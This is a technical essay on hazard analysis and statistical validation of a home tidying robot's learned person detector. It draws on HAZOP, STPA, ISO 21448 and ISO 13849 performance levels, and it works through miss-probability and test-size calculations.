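Guiochet's running example is MIRAS, a robotic walker that helps elderly people stand up, walk and sit down. The use case for standing up has nine conditions, and applying six guide words to each gives 54 possible deviations. One condition is that the robot is in front of the patient. The guide word "no" covers the case where it is not, and the patient may fall while trying to stand. Guiochet's team rated such a fall as catastrophic, and it can happen even when no part of the robot is broken.

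The same guide words apply to the example robot. Suppose the task is to pick up a blanket, and one condition is that nobody is under or beside it.

| Guide word | Deviation when the robot picks up a blanket |
|---|---|
| No | The robot grips the blanket without checking for people |
| Other than | A child is under the blanket, but the check finds nobody |
| As well as | Nobody is there, but a mug of hot tea is standing on the blanket |
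| Part of | The robot checks beside the blanket but not under it |
| Early | The robot checks from across the room, and a child crawls under before it arrives |
| Late | The robot checks only after the gripper has begun to close |

Only the deviation under "other than" is clearly a detector error. Even a perfect detector would miss a child who crawls under the blanket after the check, but the manufacturer can deal with that case by having the robot repeat the check just before gripping. Molloy (2022) applies HAZOP to the perception systems themselves, which build the picture of the surroundings that an autonomous system uses to make decisions.

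Guiochet's team used the method in research projects with manufacturers including KUKA and Airbus. It does not find every hazard, and Guiochet says no single technique can. The results depend heavily on the analysts, who may interpret the same guide word differently. The number of combinations also grows quickly. MIRAS has 15 use cases, so at 54 deviations each, the team would have about 800 to discuss before reaching the sequence and mode diagrams.

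### Unsafe commands in STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats an accident as a problem of control. The analyst asks which commands would be dangerous and why a controller, whether software or a person, might give them. For the example robot the analysis goes as follows:

1. Name the losses and the hazards that lead to them. The loss is an injured child, and the hazard is that the robot moves or grips while a person is in the way.
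2. Draw the control structure. A parent starts and pauses the robot through an app. Planning software commands the wheels and the arm, and the camera and detector supply its information about the room.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. A command may be missing when needed, given when it is dangerous, mistimed, or ended too soon or too late. One unsafe control action is that the planner gives no stop command while a child lies in the robot's path.
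4. Find scenarios that would explain each unsafe control action, and write constraints that prevent them.

The missing stop command has several possible explanations. The detector may have missed the child. It may have reported the child in only one image, and the tracking software discarded the report as noise. The planner may have used a map of the floor from before the child lay down. Or the robot may have stopped correctly, and a parent who saw only a blanket in front of it pressed "resume". FMEA would probably not find the last case, because every part, including the detector, works correctly. A possible constraint is that "resume" must not cancel a stop for a person until the robot has checked the area again.

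*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) points out that STPA covers both faults and functional insufficiencies. A manufacturer therefore doesn't have to decide in advance which of the two a miss is.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) combines STPA with SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for computer systems, to analyse a robot whose two arms support patients with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray. Many of the hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people or software misreading the state of the system, rather than from failed components. The robot is a research prototype in a clinic, where a radiographer supervises every step. A home robot works around people with no training, so misunderstandings about what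 it is doing should be at least as common there.

### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

STPA identifies the scenario "the detector misses the child" but offers little help in finding out when that happens. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, focuses on that question. Its stated scope is series-production road vehicles, so a robot manufacturer can borrow its method but cannot claim conformity with it.

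Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, describe the process clause by clause. Developers specify the system and its operating conditions, identify hazardous behaviour and set criteria for acceptable risk. If people could suffer harm and could not easily prevent it, the developers look for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that activate them. They estimate how likely the resulting hazards are and change the design if the risk is too high. They then test the known dangerous scenarios before searching for unknown ones, and they continue that search after the vehicles are on the road.

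*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a car whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. This does not matter on a straight road, but on a curve the radar is late to detect a slower vehicle ahead. Unlike "detector wrong", this description gives the engineer a specific cause to address. The manufacturer can fit a wider radar, slow the car on bends, or restrict the function to straight roads.

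Analysts can search for triggering conditions systematically by starting from the operating conditions and adding one complication at a time, as *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) does. For the living room, they might begin with a child lying on a bare floor in daylight, then add a blanket, then remove the blanket and dim the light. Keeping the complications separate lets them see which one caused a problem. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) use STPA to identify triggering conditions in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, so manufacturers do not have to choose between STPA and triggering-condition analysis.

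Czarnecki and Kuwajima found that ISO 21448 has no concept for sequences of errors. This matters for cameras because missing an object in one image is usually harmless, but missing it in many consecutive images can cause a collision. They therefore work backwards from the collision to the pattern of errors that would produce it. Suppose the example robot could first detect a child from 2 m away and needs 20 cm to react and brake. That leaves 1.8 m, during which the camera takes 30 images. Each miss delays the stop by 6 cm, and if the robot misses the child in all 30 images, it can no longer stop in time.

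The pattern of misses can matter more than their number. The software might stop the robot only after three detections in a row, to avoid stopping for every false alarm. If the detector repeatedly reports the child in two images and misses the child in the next, it is right in 20 of the 30 images, but the robot never stops. Czarnecki and Kuwajima put such patterns into a modified fault tree, where "no three detections in a row during the approach" could replace "detector wrong". They can then derive upper limits on how often each pattern may occur. Showing that a detector stays below such a limit still requires testing.

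Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm warn against exempting parts from this search because a conventional analysis has rated them non-critical. Their example is a driver-assistance function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The conventional analysis gave the function no safety rating because the driver remains responsible. The analysis under ISO 21448 found that severe injuries were possible if perception software wrongly judged a road suitable. A robot manufacturer could make the same mistake by assuming that a parent is always watching.

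### An error table for the tidying robot

The guide words in SHARD are omission, commission, early, late and value. For a detector's output, an omission is a missed detection, a commission is a false alarm, and a wrong value can be a wrong class or position. Describing flickering, where a detection comes and goes from image to image, requires the error patterns of Czarnecki and Kuwajima. The illustrative estimates below are for a home with a two-year-old and no protective measure other than the detector.

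| Error | Triggering condition | Hazardous event | Severity | Exposure | Chance of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | Child under a blanket with one foot showing | Robot rolls onto the child's foot or hand | Serious | Weekly | Very low: the child can't see the robot |
| False alarm | Coat on a chair resembles a person | Robot stops in a dark hallway and someone trips over it | Slight, but serious for a frail person | Daily | Good in daylight, low at night |
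| Wrong class | Small hand in a striped sleeve among socks | Gripper closes on the hand | Slight to serious, depending on grip force | Daily | Low once the gripper closes |
| Wrong position | Mirror or glossy floor distorts the estimated distance | Arm swings through the space where the child's face is | Serious if it hits an eye | Monthly | Low: the arm is already close |
| Late detection | Child runs out from behind the sofa | Robot can't brake in time and knocks the child over | Usually slight | Daily | Low for a toddler, good for an adult |
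| Flickering detection | Stripes of sunlight through a blind fall on the child | Software never gets enough detections in a row to stop | Serious | On sunny days | Low: the child doesn't expect the robot to keep coming |

The table helps with design even without a probability for each error. A limit on grip force reduces the severity of the wrong-class error, however often the detector makes it. False alarms also belong in the analysis, because a robot that stops somewhere unexpected is an obstacle. Tuning the detector to report people more readily would reduce misses but increase these stops, so the manufacturer has to consider both rows together.

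The avoidance ratings in the last column depend largely on whether a two-year-old could get out of the way. An adult sees a slow robot coming and steps aside, so an analyst who pictures an adult would rate avoidance as good in most rows. The draft of ISO 13482 has a clause on how people become aware of robots, but lights and sounds that warn an adult may attract a toddler.

### The pan of hot oil

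Some dangerous mistakes do not appear in the table because the detector gives the right label. Suppose a family asks the robot to clear the cooker. The detector correctly identifies and locates a pan, but the pan is full of hot oil and the software treats it as empty. The robot tilts it on the way to the sink and burns someone. The danger depends on what is in the pan and how hot it is, and a detector trained to recognise pans reports neither.

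*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that looks for hazards of this kind before a robot starts a task. A language model examines the command alone, then with the scene, then with information about the user as well. Each time, it looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. Consequential hazards are results that become dangerous later, such as an object left where someone could trip over it. A separate program with fixed rules then allows the task, refuses it or asks the user a question. In tests with 230 commands, SafeGate accepted far fewer defective commands than existing systems and still accepted most harmless ones.

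Obi and colleagues adapted their categories from ISO 13482 and ISO 12100, but the connection to ISO 13482 is loose. They cite its clauses 5.4 and 5.5 for psychological and operational hazards, whereas in the 2014 edition those clauses deal with starting the robot and with electrostatic potential.

For the pan, the analysis would identify a risk of burns, made worse by a toddler in the kitchen. But SafeGate takes a description of the scene as input, and if that description contains "empty pan", the rules give it no reason to refuse. A safer rule would treat the contents as unknown until a temperature sensor or a person has confirmed them. SafeGate does ask the user when it detects that critical information is missing.

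It also asks the user for help when it finds a hazard outside its library, and has them create a new entry. This is practical in a laboratory, but in a home a parent would have to do part of the hazard analysis, even though ISO's 2019 guide leaves responsibility for autonomous decisions with the manufacturer.

### Why the list stays incomplete

Every method so far depends on someone thinking of the blanket, the mirror or the striped sunlight. Failures observed in trials, such as those Kurzidem and colleagues recorded in their industrial hall, can extend the list, but only with conditions that occurred during the trials. Combinations are also hard to cover, because twenty triggering conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A detector may cope with a blanket in daylight and with a bare floor at dusk, yet fail with a blanket at dusk.

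Computers can search some of these combinations. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) put a simulated worker into models of six industrial robot cells, each with a deliberate safety flaw. The worker could combine six ways of walking with six upper-body postures, giving 36 actions per step and about 2.8 trillion sequences of eight steps. A search algorithm learned to provoke dangerous situations by earning rewards for them. With at most 320 attempts per run, it missed the flaw in one of 60 runs, while a random search missed it in seven.

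The result is encouraging for finding flaws in layout and programming, but it does not show how many flaws such a search would find in a home. The researchers planted one flaw in each cell, and the simulated worker moved like an adult. To look for missed detections, a manufacturer would also have to simulate the camera's images accurately enough that the detector fails on the same scenes as in reality. Huck and colleagues present the search as a supplement to a thorough hazard analysis.

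### People adapt to the robot

Even a complete list of today's triggering conditions would go out of date, because people change their behaviour once they live with a robot. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, makes this his central objection to ISO 13482 in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (19 May 2026). He argues that safety is "not a fixed property of the machine alone", because the robot changes what people do, which in turn changes what the robot perceives and does next.

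Suppose the example robot stops reliably for a toddler during its first month. The toddler learns that stepping in front of it makes it stop, and turns this into a game. The parents, who used to stay in the room, start cooking in the next room. Exposure rises and the chance of avoidance falls, although the detector and its miss rate are unchanged. The manufacturer's original risk estimate is now too low, partly because the robot's reliability changed how the family behaves around it.

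Lee also rejects narrowing the operating conditions as a remedy, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home, and a robot that is safe only without them would be of little use. According to Lee, ISO 13482 acknowledges hazards such as incorrect autonomous decisions but has no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that arise between people and robots.

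Hazard analysis can already include people's behaviour. HAZOP-UML applies guide words to the patient's actions as well as the robot's, and STPA can treat a parent with an app as one of the controllers. Stefanakos and colleagues found hazards that arise from this kind of interaction and turned them into requirements that rely less on people's timing and interpretation. Engineers also know that a robot's perception and action influence each other. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, describes physical action as a closed loop in which a robot changes what it will observe next. For example, a robot's arm can hide an object from the camera as it reaches for it, and for the tidying robot that object could be a hand.

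Inherently safe design is another response, because a gripper too weak to injure a finger still can't injure one when a toddler starts playing with it.

The reply shows that existing methods need not overlook the problem, but it does not supply the missing numbers. An analyst can write "parents stop supervising" into an STPA scenario without knowing whether this happens in 5% or 80% of homes, or after how many weeks. A short trial would not settle these questions, since families may behave differently while the robot is new and researchers are watching. Lee is largely right about binding requirements, because ISO's tests for autonomous decisions are only guidelines, and the draft's mandatory annex covers the performance of safety functions, not how a household adapts to them.

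Lee also asks whose behaviour a standard should treat as normal, and notes that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write it. The same question arises in the error table, where "good" avoidance for a healthy adult can be "very low" for a toddler or someone with a walking frame. The manufacturer therefore has to decide which person each estimate is about and record that choice.

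## Setting a target for missed detections and showing that it is met

The error table for the tidying robot describes risk in words such as "serious" and "weekly", but a design target has to be a number. ISO 13482 covers the step from such ratings to a required performance level. How many misses a performance level permits is disputed.

### From risk ratings to a required performance level

Under the 2024 draft of ISO 13482, manufacturers rate the severity of the possible harm, the probability that it occurs and the possibility of avoiding it. The mandatory Annex C contains the parameters for these ratings. Annex D, which is only guidance, gives an example of how to turn the ratings into a required PL or a required safety integrity level (SIL), the corresponding grade in IEC 62061.

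ISO 13849-1 contains a widely used graph that shows how such a derivation works. In place of an overall probability, it uses how often or how long people are exposed to the hazard:

| Injury and exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare exposure | a | b |
| Slight injury, frequent exposure | b | c |
| Serious injury, rare exposure | c | d |
| Serious injury, frequent exposure | d | e |

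Suppose an analyst rates the danger that the robot rolls onto a child's hand. The injury is serious and a two-year-old can hardly avoid it. If the child plays on the floor every day while the robot works, exposure is frequent and the required level is e. If the analyst considers only the child under the blanket, which happens about once a week, exposure might count as rare, which would lower the required level to d. That lower level is hard to defend, because an analyst could split any hazard into twenty rare situations and reach d for each, even though the child is in one of them every day. Changing the robot is a better way to lower the requirement. If the robot is so light and slow that it can only bruise a hand, the injury is slight and the required level falls from e to c.

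The 2014 edition fixed performance levels in advance for each type of robot. Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft (2016), in *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures*, list the levels for outdoor person carriers, the category they considered closest to a farm robot. The protective stop and collision avoidance need level e, and the emergency stop needs level d. They also report a note that level e might not be achievable for sensing, in which case the manufacturer has to reduce the risk from systematic sensor failures as far as is reasonably practicable. ISO thus accepted that sensors might not reach the level it required, and nobody can check by calculation whether a manufacturer has reduced the risk far enough.

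Fixed levels also drew criticism when ISO revised its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, argues for deriving the level from a risk assessment, with thresholds set in a mandatory annex. According to the machinery safety company IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2:2025 now lets designers either accept a default level for each safety function or justify a different one with a more comprehensive assessment and more documentation. The ISO 13482 draft also puts its parameters in a mandatory annex, so two manufacturers of similar robots should reach similar levels, provided they make the same assumptions about the child at risk.

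### Whether a miss counts as a dangerous failure

A performance level limits the PFH, which Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* describes as the probability per hour that a safety system fails dangerously and cannot perform its safety function correctly. A robot that keeps driving towards a child seems to have failed in this way, but the inputs to ISO's PFH formulas describe only a system's parts and how they connect.

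Ingibergsson and colleagues, who work on farm robots at the University of Southern Denmark, hypothesise that the performance level concerns whether a system is functioning rather than how well it detects, so it doesn't cover misses or apply directly to the detection algorithm. Developers would write the algorithm under strict coding rules and test its detection against a separate performance standard. The safety function would only have to verify that the camera and software were working.

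They tried this with a stereo camera and two simple rules. One required the image to use at least a tenth of the available brightness levels. The other required more than 900 measured points in the area where a known landmark stood, a white board with a black cross. The software detected a fully covered lens, but neither rule detected a partly covered one. Better rules might detect partial covering, but they would not detect the error when the detector labels the child under the blanket "blanket", because the room is well lit and the landmark is where it should be.

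The wording of ISO 13849-1 supports the opposite view. BSI's *Reducing the health and safety risks of machinery* explains that a performance level grades the ability to perform a safety function "under foreseeable conditions". A child under a blanket is foreseeable in any home with children, so however reliable its relays are, a stop function that works only for people in full view does not perform under foreseeable conditions.

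*Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?*, from the automation company Omron, raises a broader objection. Safety calculations assume a constant probability of failure during use, but an AI system's error probability changes as its inputs move away from the training data. A good test result therefore describes the system only at the time of the test. Omron concludes that robot makers should use AI only in functions on which safety does not depend. Part of the argument is weak, because it assumes that an AI system can give different outputs for the same input, and a detector with fixed parameters does not. But error rates do change in a home. The same detector will miss more people in winter, when they use blankets, or after the family has a baby.

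Standards for conventional sensors suggest how to set a target for missed detections, because they limit misses directly and separately from the PFH. The IEC specification for protective stereo cameras requires the camera to detect a test object anywhere in the detection zone with a probability of at least 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which permits about three misses in ten million. India adopted this specification unchanged as *Safety of Machinery — Electro-Sensitive Protective Equipment* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024). The latest edition of the IEC standard for laser scanners changed the minimum probability of detection for one class of device (IEC, 2025).

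A camera maker can support such a figure without running ten million trials. If errors in the measured distance follow a normal distribution, an error of more than five standard deviations in one direction has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The maker measures the standard deviation and adds a margin of five times that size around the detection zone, so a standard deviation of 2 cm gives a margin of 10 cm. This method doesn't work for a learned detector, because if the detector classifies a child as a blanket, a wider margin doesn't correct the classification. IEC also excludes complex classification of objects and moving installations from the stereo specification, and the tidying robot involves both.

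IEC is also turning its broader sensor specification, IEC/TS 62998-1, into a full standard. The draft, IEC's *Varnost strojev* (Slovenian for "safety of machinery", 2026), has tables that limit the loss of detection capability and set a minimum decision probability, and a table of the demand rates used to calculate limits for loss of detection. A manufacturer can similarly derive a limit on a learned detector's misses from the PFH, even if misses don't belong in the PFH by definition.

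### Converting the limit into a miss probability

The conversion is a multiplication:

dangerous events per hour = demands per hour × probability of a miss per demand

Suppose someone is in the example robot's way once every two hours, or 0.5 times an hour. If the limit is 10⁻⁵ dangerous events an hour, the upper end of level b, the permitted miss probability is 10⁻⁵ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one miss in 50,000 encounters.

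Hardware failures count toward the same allowance as misses. Schneider Electric adds the PFH values of all the parts in a safety function, and the hourly rate of misses can be added to that total. If the camera, computer and brakes together have 3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, 7 × 10⁻⁶ an hour remains for misses, and the permitted miss probability falls to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

The process industry has long used both kinds of measure. Engineers use the average probability of failure on demand for a safety function that rarely has to act, such as a valve that prevents a tank from overfilling, and the PFH for one in continuous use. Researchers at the Norwegian university NTNU and the research institute SINTEF point out that the industry's standard, IEC 61511, permits both measures for functions with frequent demands and gives no guidance on choosing between them. Household robots also fall into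 this range between rare and continuous use.

Both factors in this multiplication are hard to determine. A whole encounter has to count as one demand. If a child lies in the robot's path for ten seconds, the camera takes 100 images, but the robot only has to stop once. The number of encounters also depends on the household. A toddler who makes a game of stepping in front of the robot could raise it from 0.5 to 20 an hour, which would lower the permitted miss probability per encounter to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

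Most of those extra encounters would be easy, because the toddler is upright and in full view. The miss probability is an average over easy and hard encounters, and the hard ones can account for most of it. Suppose the detector misses one in a million people in full view and one in fifty children half covered by a blanket, and that these children make up 1% of encounters. The average is 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 0.02, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times the limit. Almost all of it comes from the half-covered children, so halving the miss rate for people in full view would barely change it.

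Many misses will injure nobody, because the child happens to roll away in time. The analyst has already used the possibility of avoidance to choose the performance level, so multiplying by that chance as well would count it twice and make the target too lenient. It would also violate the logical independence of the parameters, which IEC's technical report *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* lists among the basics of this kind of assessment.

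### The Fraunhofer person-detection study

Kurzidem and colleagues applied a performance level to a real learned detector for the robot arm that had to stop for people in an industrial hall. Their top-level requirement was that a forceful collision between the arm and a person be improbable. From this they derived a requirement that the learned model have a "sufficiently low" rate of misses within the stated operating conditions. They defined "sufficiently low" as performance level b, or fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.

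Three cameras on the ceiling recorded colour and depth from different angles, so that one camera could see a person hidden from another. The researchers themselves labelled the people and driverless vehicles in the images. In the 2,520 frames used for evaluation, the detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 annotated people. This miss rate of about 0.25 is far too high to satisfy the requirement directly.

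This does not mean that the detector would miss a quarter of the workers on an ordinary day. The researchers had looked for scenes in which common detection algorithms struggle, and the test set included people who were partly hidden, unusually dressed or completely covered. They sorted the dangerous situations they found into three groups:

- **Occlusion:** something hides part or all of the person, such as a box they are carrying.
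- **Unusual poses:** the person is crouching, lying down or bending to tie a shoe, while most training images show people standing or walking.
- **Unexpected appearance:** clothing such as a fire protection suit makes the person look unlike the people in the training data.

The child under the blanket belongs in all three groups at once.

Kurzidem and colleagues then considered combining several frames. If the safety function fails only when the detector misses a person in *n* consecutive frames, and misses are independent between frames, the probability of failure is 0.2518ⁿ. Eight frames give 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, slightly above the limit of 10⁻⁵. Nine give about 4 × 10⁻⁶, so they concluded that nine frames would satisfy the requirement.

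They state that the calculation holds only if the frames are statistically independent, which they equate with having no systematic errors or functional insufficiencies. They then show two functional insufficiencies they had found, a person tying a shoe and a person hidden behind a box, so the condition is not met. They present the calculation as one step in an iterative development process, with countermeasures to follow, and not as proof that the detector is safe.

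The comparison also mixes units. The result of 4 × 10⁻⁶ is a probability for one window of nine frames, while level b limits failures per hour. Comparing them requires knowing how many encounters an hour depend on such a window. At 0.5 encounters an hour, the failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is well within level b and would also meet level c. If every window were a new encounter, a camera taking 10 images a second would produce 4,000 encounters an hour, and the failure rate would be 0.016 an hour, or one failure every 61 hours. This rate is unrealistically high, because people do not arrive every 0.9 seconds, but it shows how much the result depends on the number of encounters an hour, which the calculation omits.

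This mistake is easy to fix if the frames are independent. Each additional frame divides the miss probability by about four, so ten frames are enough for 5 encounters an hour and twelve for 50. However, using more frames means a later stop and more false alarms. If one frame in a hundred contains a false alarm and a single detection stops the machine, about 9% of nine-frame windows will cause a needless stop.

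### Misses that repeat from frame to frame

The assumption of independence is much harder to repair. Suppose the detector misses 1% of the people it encounters in every frame, because they are under blankets or in some other situation that it cannot handle. For everyone else, each frame is an independent chance with miss probability *q*. The probability of missing a person in all *n* frames is then

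0.01 + 0.99 × *q*ⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as *n* grows, but the first stays the same, so no number of frames brings the total below 0.01. The table uses *q* = 0.244, which gives the same average single-frame miss rate as the Fraunhofer test.

| Consecutive frames | Miss probability if all frames are independent | Miss probability if 1% of people are missed in every frame |
|---|---|---|
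| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| 9 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |
| 30 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01 |

At 0.5 encounters an hour, a miss probability of 0.01 means one dangerous event every 200 hours, which is 500 times the limit for level b. A robot that works two hours a day would reach 200 hours in a little over three months.

Both detectors have the same miss rate per frame, so a manufacturer cannot use that rate to tell which one it has built. The 1,897 misses in the Fraunhofer test could be isolated errors, or could come from 63 people whom the detector missed about 30 times each. A manufacturer has to record entire encounters and count how many end without a detection in time. Engineers can still combine frames to remove errors caused by image noise or brief blur, but they have to test the combined result separately.

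### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose the manufacturer records *n* independent encounters and the detector misses nobody. If its true miss probability is *p*, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true value is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the required number of encounters without a miss is about 3/*p*. For *p* = 2 × 10⁻⁵, that is about 150,000. The table shows the same calculation for the upper limit of each performance level, assuming 0.5 encounters an hour and making no allowance for hardware failures.

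| Performance level | Permitted miss probability | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 15,000 |
| b | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 150,000 |
| c | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 |
| d | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 million |
| e | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 million |

At 0.5 encounters an hour, the 150,000 encounters needed for level b would take 300,000 hours of operation. A thousand trial robots working two hours a day would need 150 days. For level d they would need more than four years, by which time the manufacturer would probably have replaced the model. Staging 150,000 encounters in a laboratory, at five minutes each, would take 12,500 hours, or about six years of normal working time for one team.

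Even a good detector can fail a test that allows no misses. A detector with a true miss probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶, ten times better than level b requires here, still has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 150,000 encounters. The manufacturer can allow for misses by planning a longer test, of about 237,000 encounters for one miss or 315,000 for two. It has to choose the rule before testing, because a team that extends the test after every miss until it passes no longer has 95% confidence in the result. IEC's *Reliability testing* (2023) contains ready-made test plans with lines that mark when to accept and when to reject a product. These plans assume a constant failure rate, an assumption that Omron disputes for AI.

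Large blind spots are much easier to find. If the detector always misses 1% of the people it encounters, 300 independent encounters are enough to reveal this with 95% confidence. Testing hard cases separately also helps, because it exposes the most likely failures early. If half-covered children make up 1% of encounters, the manufacturer can stage 3,000 of those encounters. If the detector misses none, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a thousand such children, which adds at most 10⁻⁵ to the overall miss probability. That uses half the allowance for level b, so ordinary encounters can add only about 10⁻⁵, and showing this takes another 300,000 encounters. Separate testing therefore does not shorten the whole programme. The calculation also depends on knowing that half-covered children make up 1% of encounters and not 5%.

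### Why data from one home count for less

The 3/*p* rule applies only to independent encounters, and images from a single encounter are nearly identical. If a test set of 150,000 images contains 500 encounters with 300 images each, a perfect result supports a miss probability of at most 0.006, not 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Separate encounters in the same home are not independent either. They involve the same child, carpet, blankets and window light. If the detector recognises the child under one of those blankets on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday, so the second success adds little information about other homes.

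Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss. If each home contributes *m* encounters and the correlation between encounters in the same home is *ρ*, then *n* encounters are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. Suppose the manufacturer records 1,500 encounters in each of 100 homes and the correlation is 0.1. The 150,000 encounters are then worth only about 1,000. However long the recording lasts, no home can count for more than 1/*ρ* = 10 independent encounters, so the manufacturer would need about 15,000 homes. The formula concerns the precision of an average and is only a rough guide for very rare events, and the correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. The direction is clear, though. A hundred encounters in each of a thousand homes are worth far more than a thousand encounters in each of a hundred.

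The trial homes must also resemble those of future customers. Families who volunteer may be tidier, have better lighting or own fewer pets, and adding more families of the same kind doesn't correct the difference.

### What happens when a test set is reused

A test set loses value each time developers use it to improve the detector. Suppose the detector misses a child under a striped blanket. The team adds similar pictures to the training data and retrains the detector, which then passes. The new result shows that the detector can now find a child under this blanket, but it is weak evidence that the detector would find one under a checked blanket.

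Choosing a detector by its test results causes a similar problem, even if nobody trains on the test images. A detector whose miss probability is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a team tests 20 such detectors and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In practice, versions of one detector make similar errors, so the chance is lower, but it is still above 5%.

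Kurzidem and colleagues added to their test data whenever they found a new difficulty or an underrepresented situation, and compared different algorithms on it. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but for a final estimate a manufacturer needs a separate set of encounters that developers have never seen, and should use it only once. If the detector fails, the team can study the failures, but the next version needs new encounters. Each set requires 150,000 encounters, so a failed final test is expensive, and the team will be strongly tempted to reuse the old set.

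### Bayesian estimates and field data

Bayesian methods let the manufacturer combine test results with what it already knew. The manufacturer describes its initial uncertainty about the miss probability as a distribution, called a prior, and updates it with each encounter. A common choice is the beta distribution, which can be updated by counting misses and detections. If the prior is Beta(*a*, *b*) and the detector misses *k* of *n* people, the new distribution is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*).

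A Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every miss probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, reduces the number of encounters the manufacturer needs by only one compared with the 3/*p* calculation. A more informative prior reduces it much more. Suppose the previous model completed a million encounters without a miss and the engineers decide that each should count as a tenth of an encounter for the new model. The prior then counts as 100,000 encounters, and 50,000 new ones are enough. But this reduction depends entirely on the factor of one tenth. An assessor who considers the new model too different from the old one could set the factor to zero, and the manufacturer would then need 150,000 new encounters.

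A prior can also represent the suspicion that the detector has a blind spot. Suppose the engineers think there is a 10% chance that it always misses some kind of encounter, and assume that it otherwise makes no mistakes. If that kind makes up 1% of encounters, 500 independent encounters without a miss reduce the chance of a blind spot to less than 0.1%. If it makes up one encounter in 100,000, 150,000 without a miss reduce the chance only to about 2.4%. Where a rare blind spot could injure a child, that remaining probability matters more than the average miss rate.

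Once the robot is on sale, data accumulate quickly. Ten thousand robots that each work two hours a day have 10,000 encounters a day at the assumed rate, and reach 150,000 in 15 days. They also operate in thousands of different homes, which largely solves the problem of correlated data. But this evidence comes too late to justify selling the first robot. Misses are also hard to count, because the detector does not report them and probably nobody will notice if a robot passes within a few centimetres of a sleeping child.

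Incomplete reporting increases the amount of data needed. If families notice and report one miss in ten, the manufacturer needs 1.5 million encounters without a report to support the same conclusion as 150,000 fully checked ones. Other sensors can help find possible misses. With the family's consent, the robot could save images for a person to check when its bumper touches something the detector had classified as a blanket. This would reveal missed detections that end in contact, but not those where the robot passes close by without touching anything.

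The standards offer little guidance on using field data for a sensor. IEC (2019) states that IEC/TS 62998-1 does not address "proven in use", the route by which IEC 61508-2 lets developers rely on a component's operating history. A manufacturer with a year of clean field data therefore has to persuade an assessor that the reports are complete, that the homes are typical and that the detector has not changed since the data were collected.

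## Deciding how far safety may depend on the learned model

Showing that a detector misses few enough people for performance level b could take 150,000 independent encounters, and level d could take ten times as many. A manufacturer can avoid much of that work by making safety depend less on the detector. At one extreme, the robot is so slow, light and weak that a miss does no serious harm. At the other, the detector alone decides whether the robot stops for a person. In between, the manufacturer can add conventional sensors, use the detector only to make the robot more cautious, or pair it with a sensor that works differently. A real robot will probably combine several of these designs.

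### Making a miss harmless

Limits on speed, mass and force come first in ISO 12100's order of measures, and they work regardless of the camera's output. At 0.6 m/s the example robot has 5.4 J of kinetic energy. The average force on a person it hits is this energy divided by the distance over which the robot stops. If padding on the robot's front compresses by 3 cm, the average force is 5.4 / 0.03 = 180 N. Padding that behaves like a spring produces a peak of twice the average, or 360 N. These figures assume that the person can't move back, like a child lying against a sofa, and that the motors stop pushing at first contact.

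| Speed | Kinetic energy | Peak force with 3 cm of padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 5.4 J | 360 N |
| 0.4 m/s | 2.4 J | 160 N |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.94 J | about 63 N |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.15 J | 10 N |

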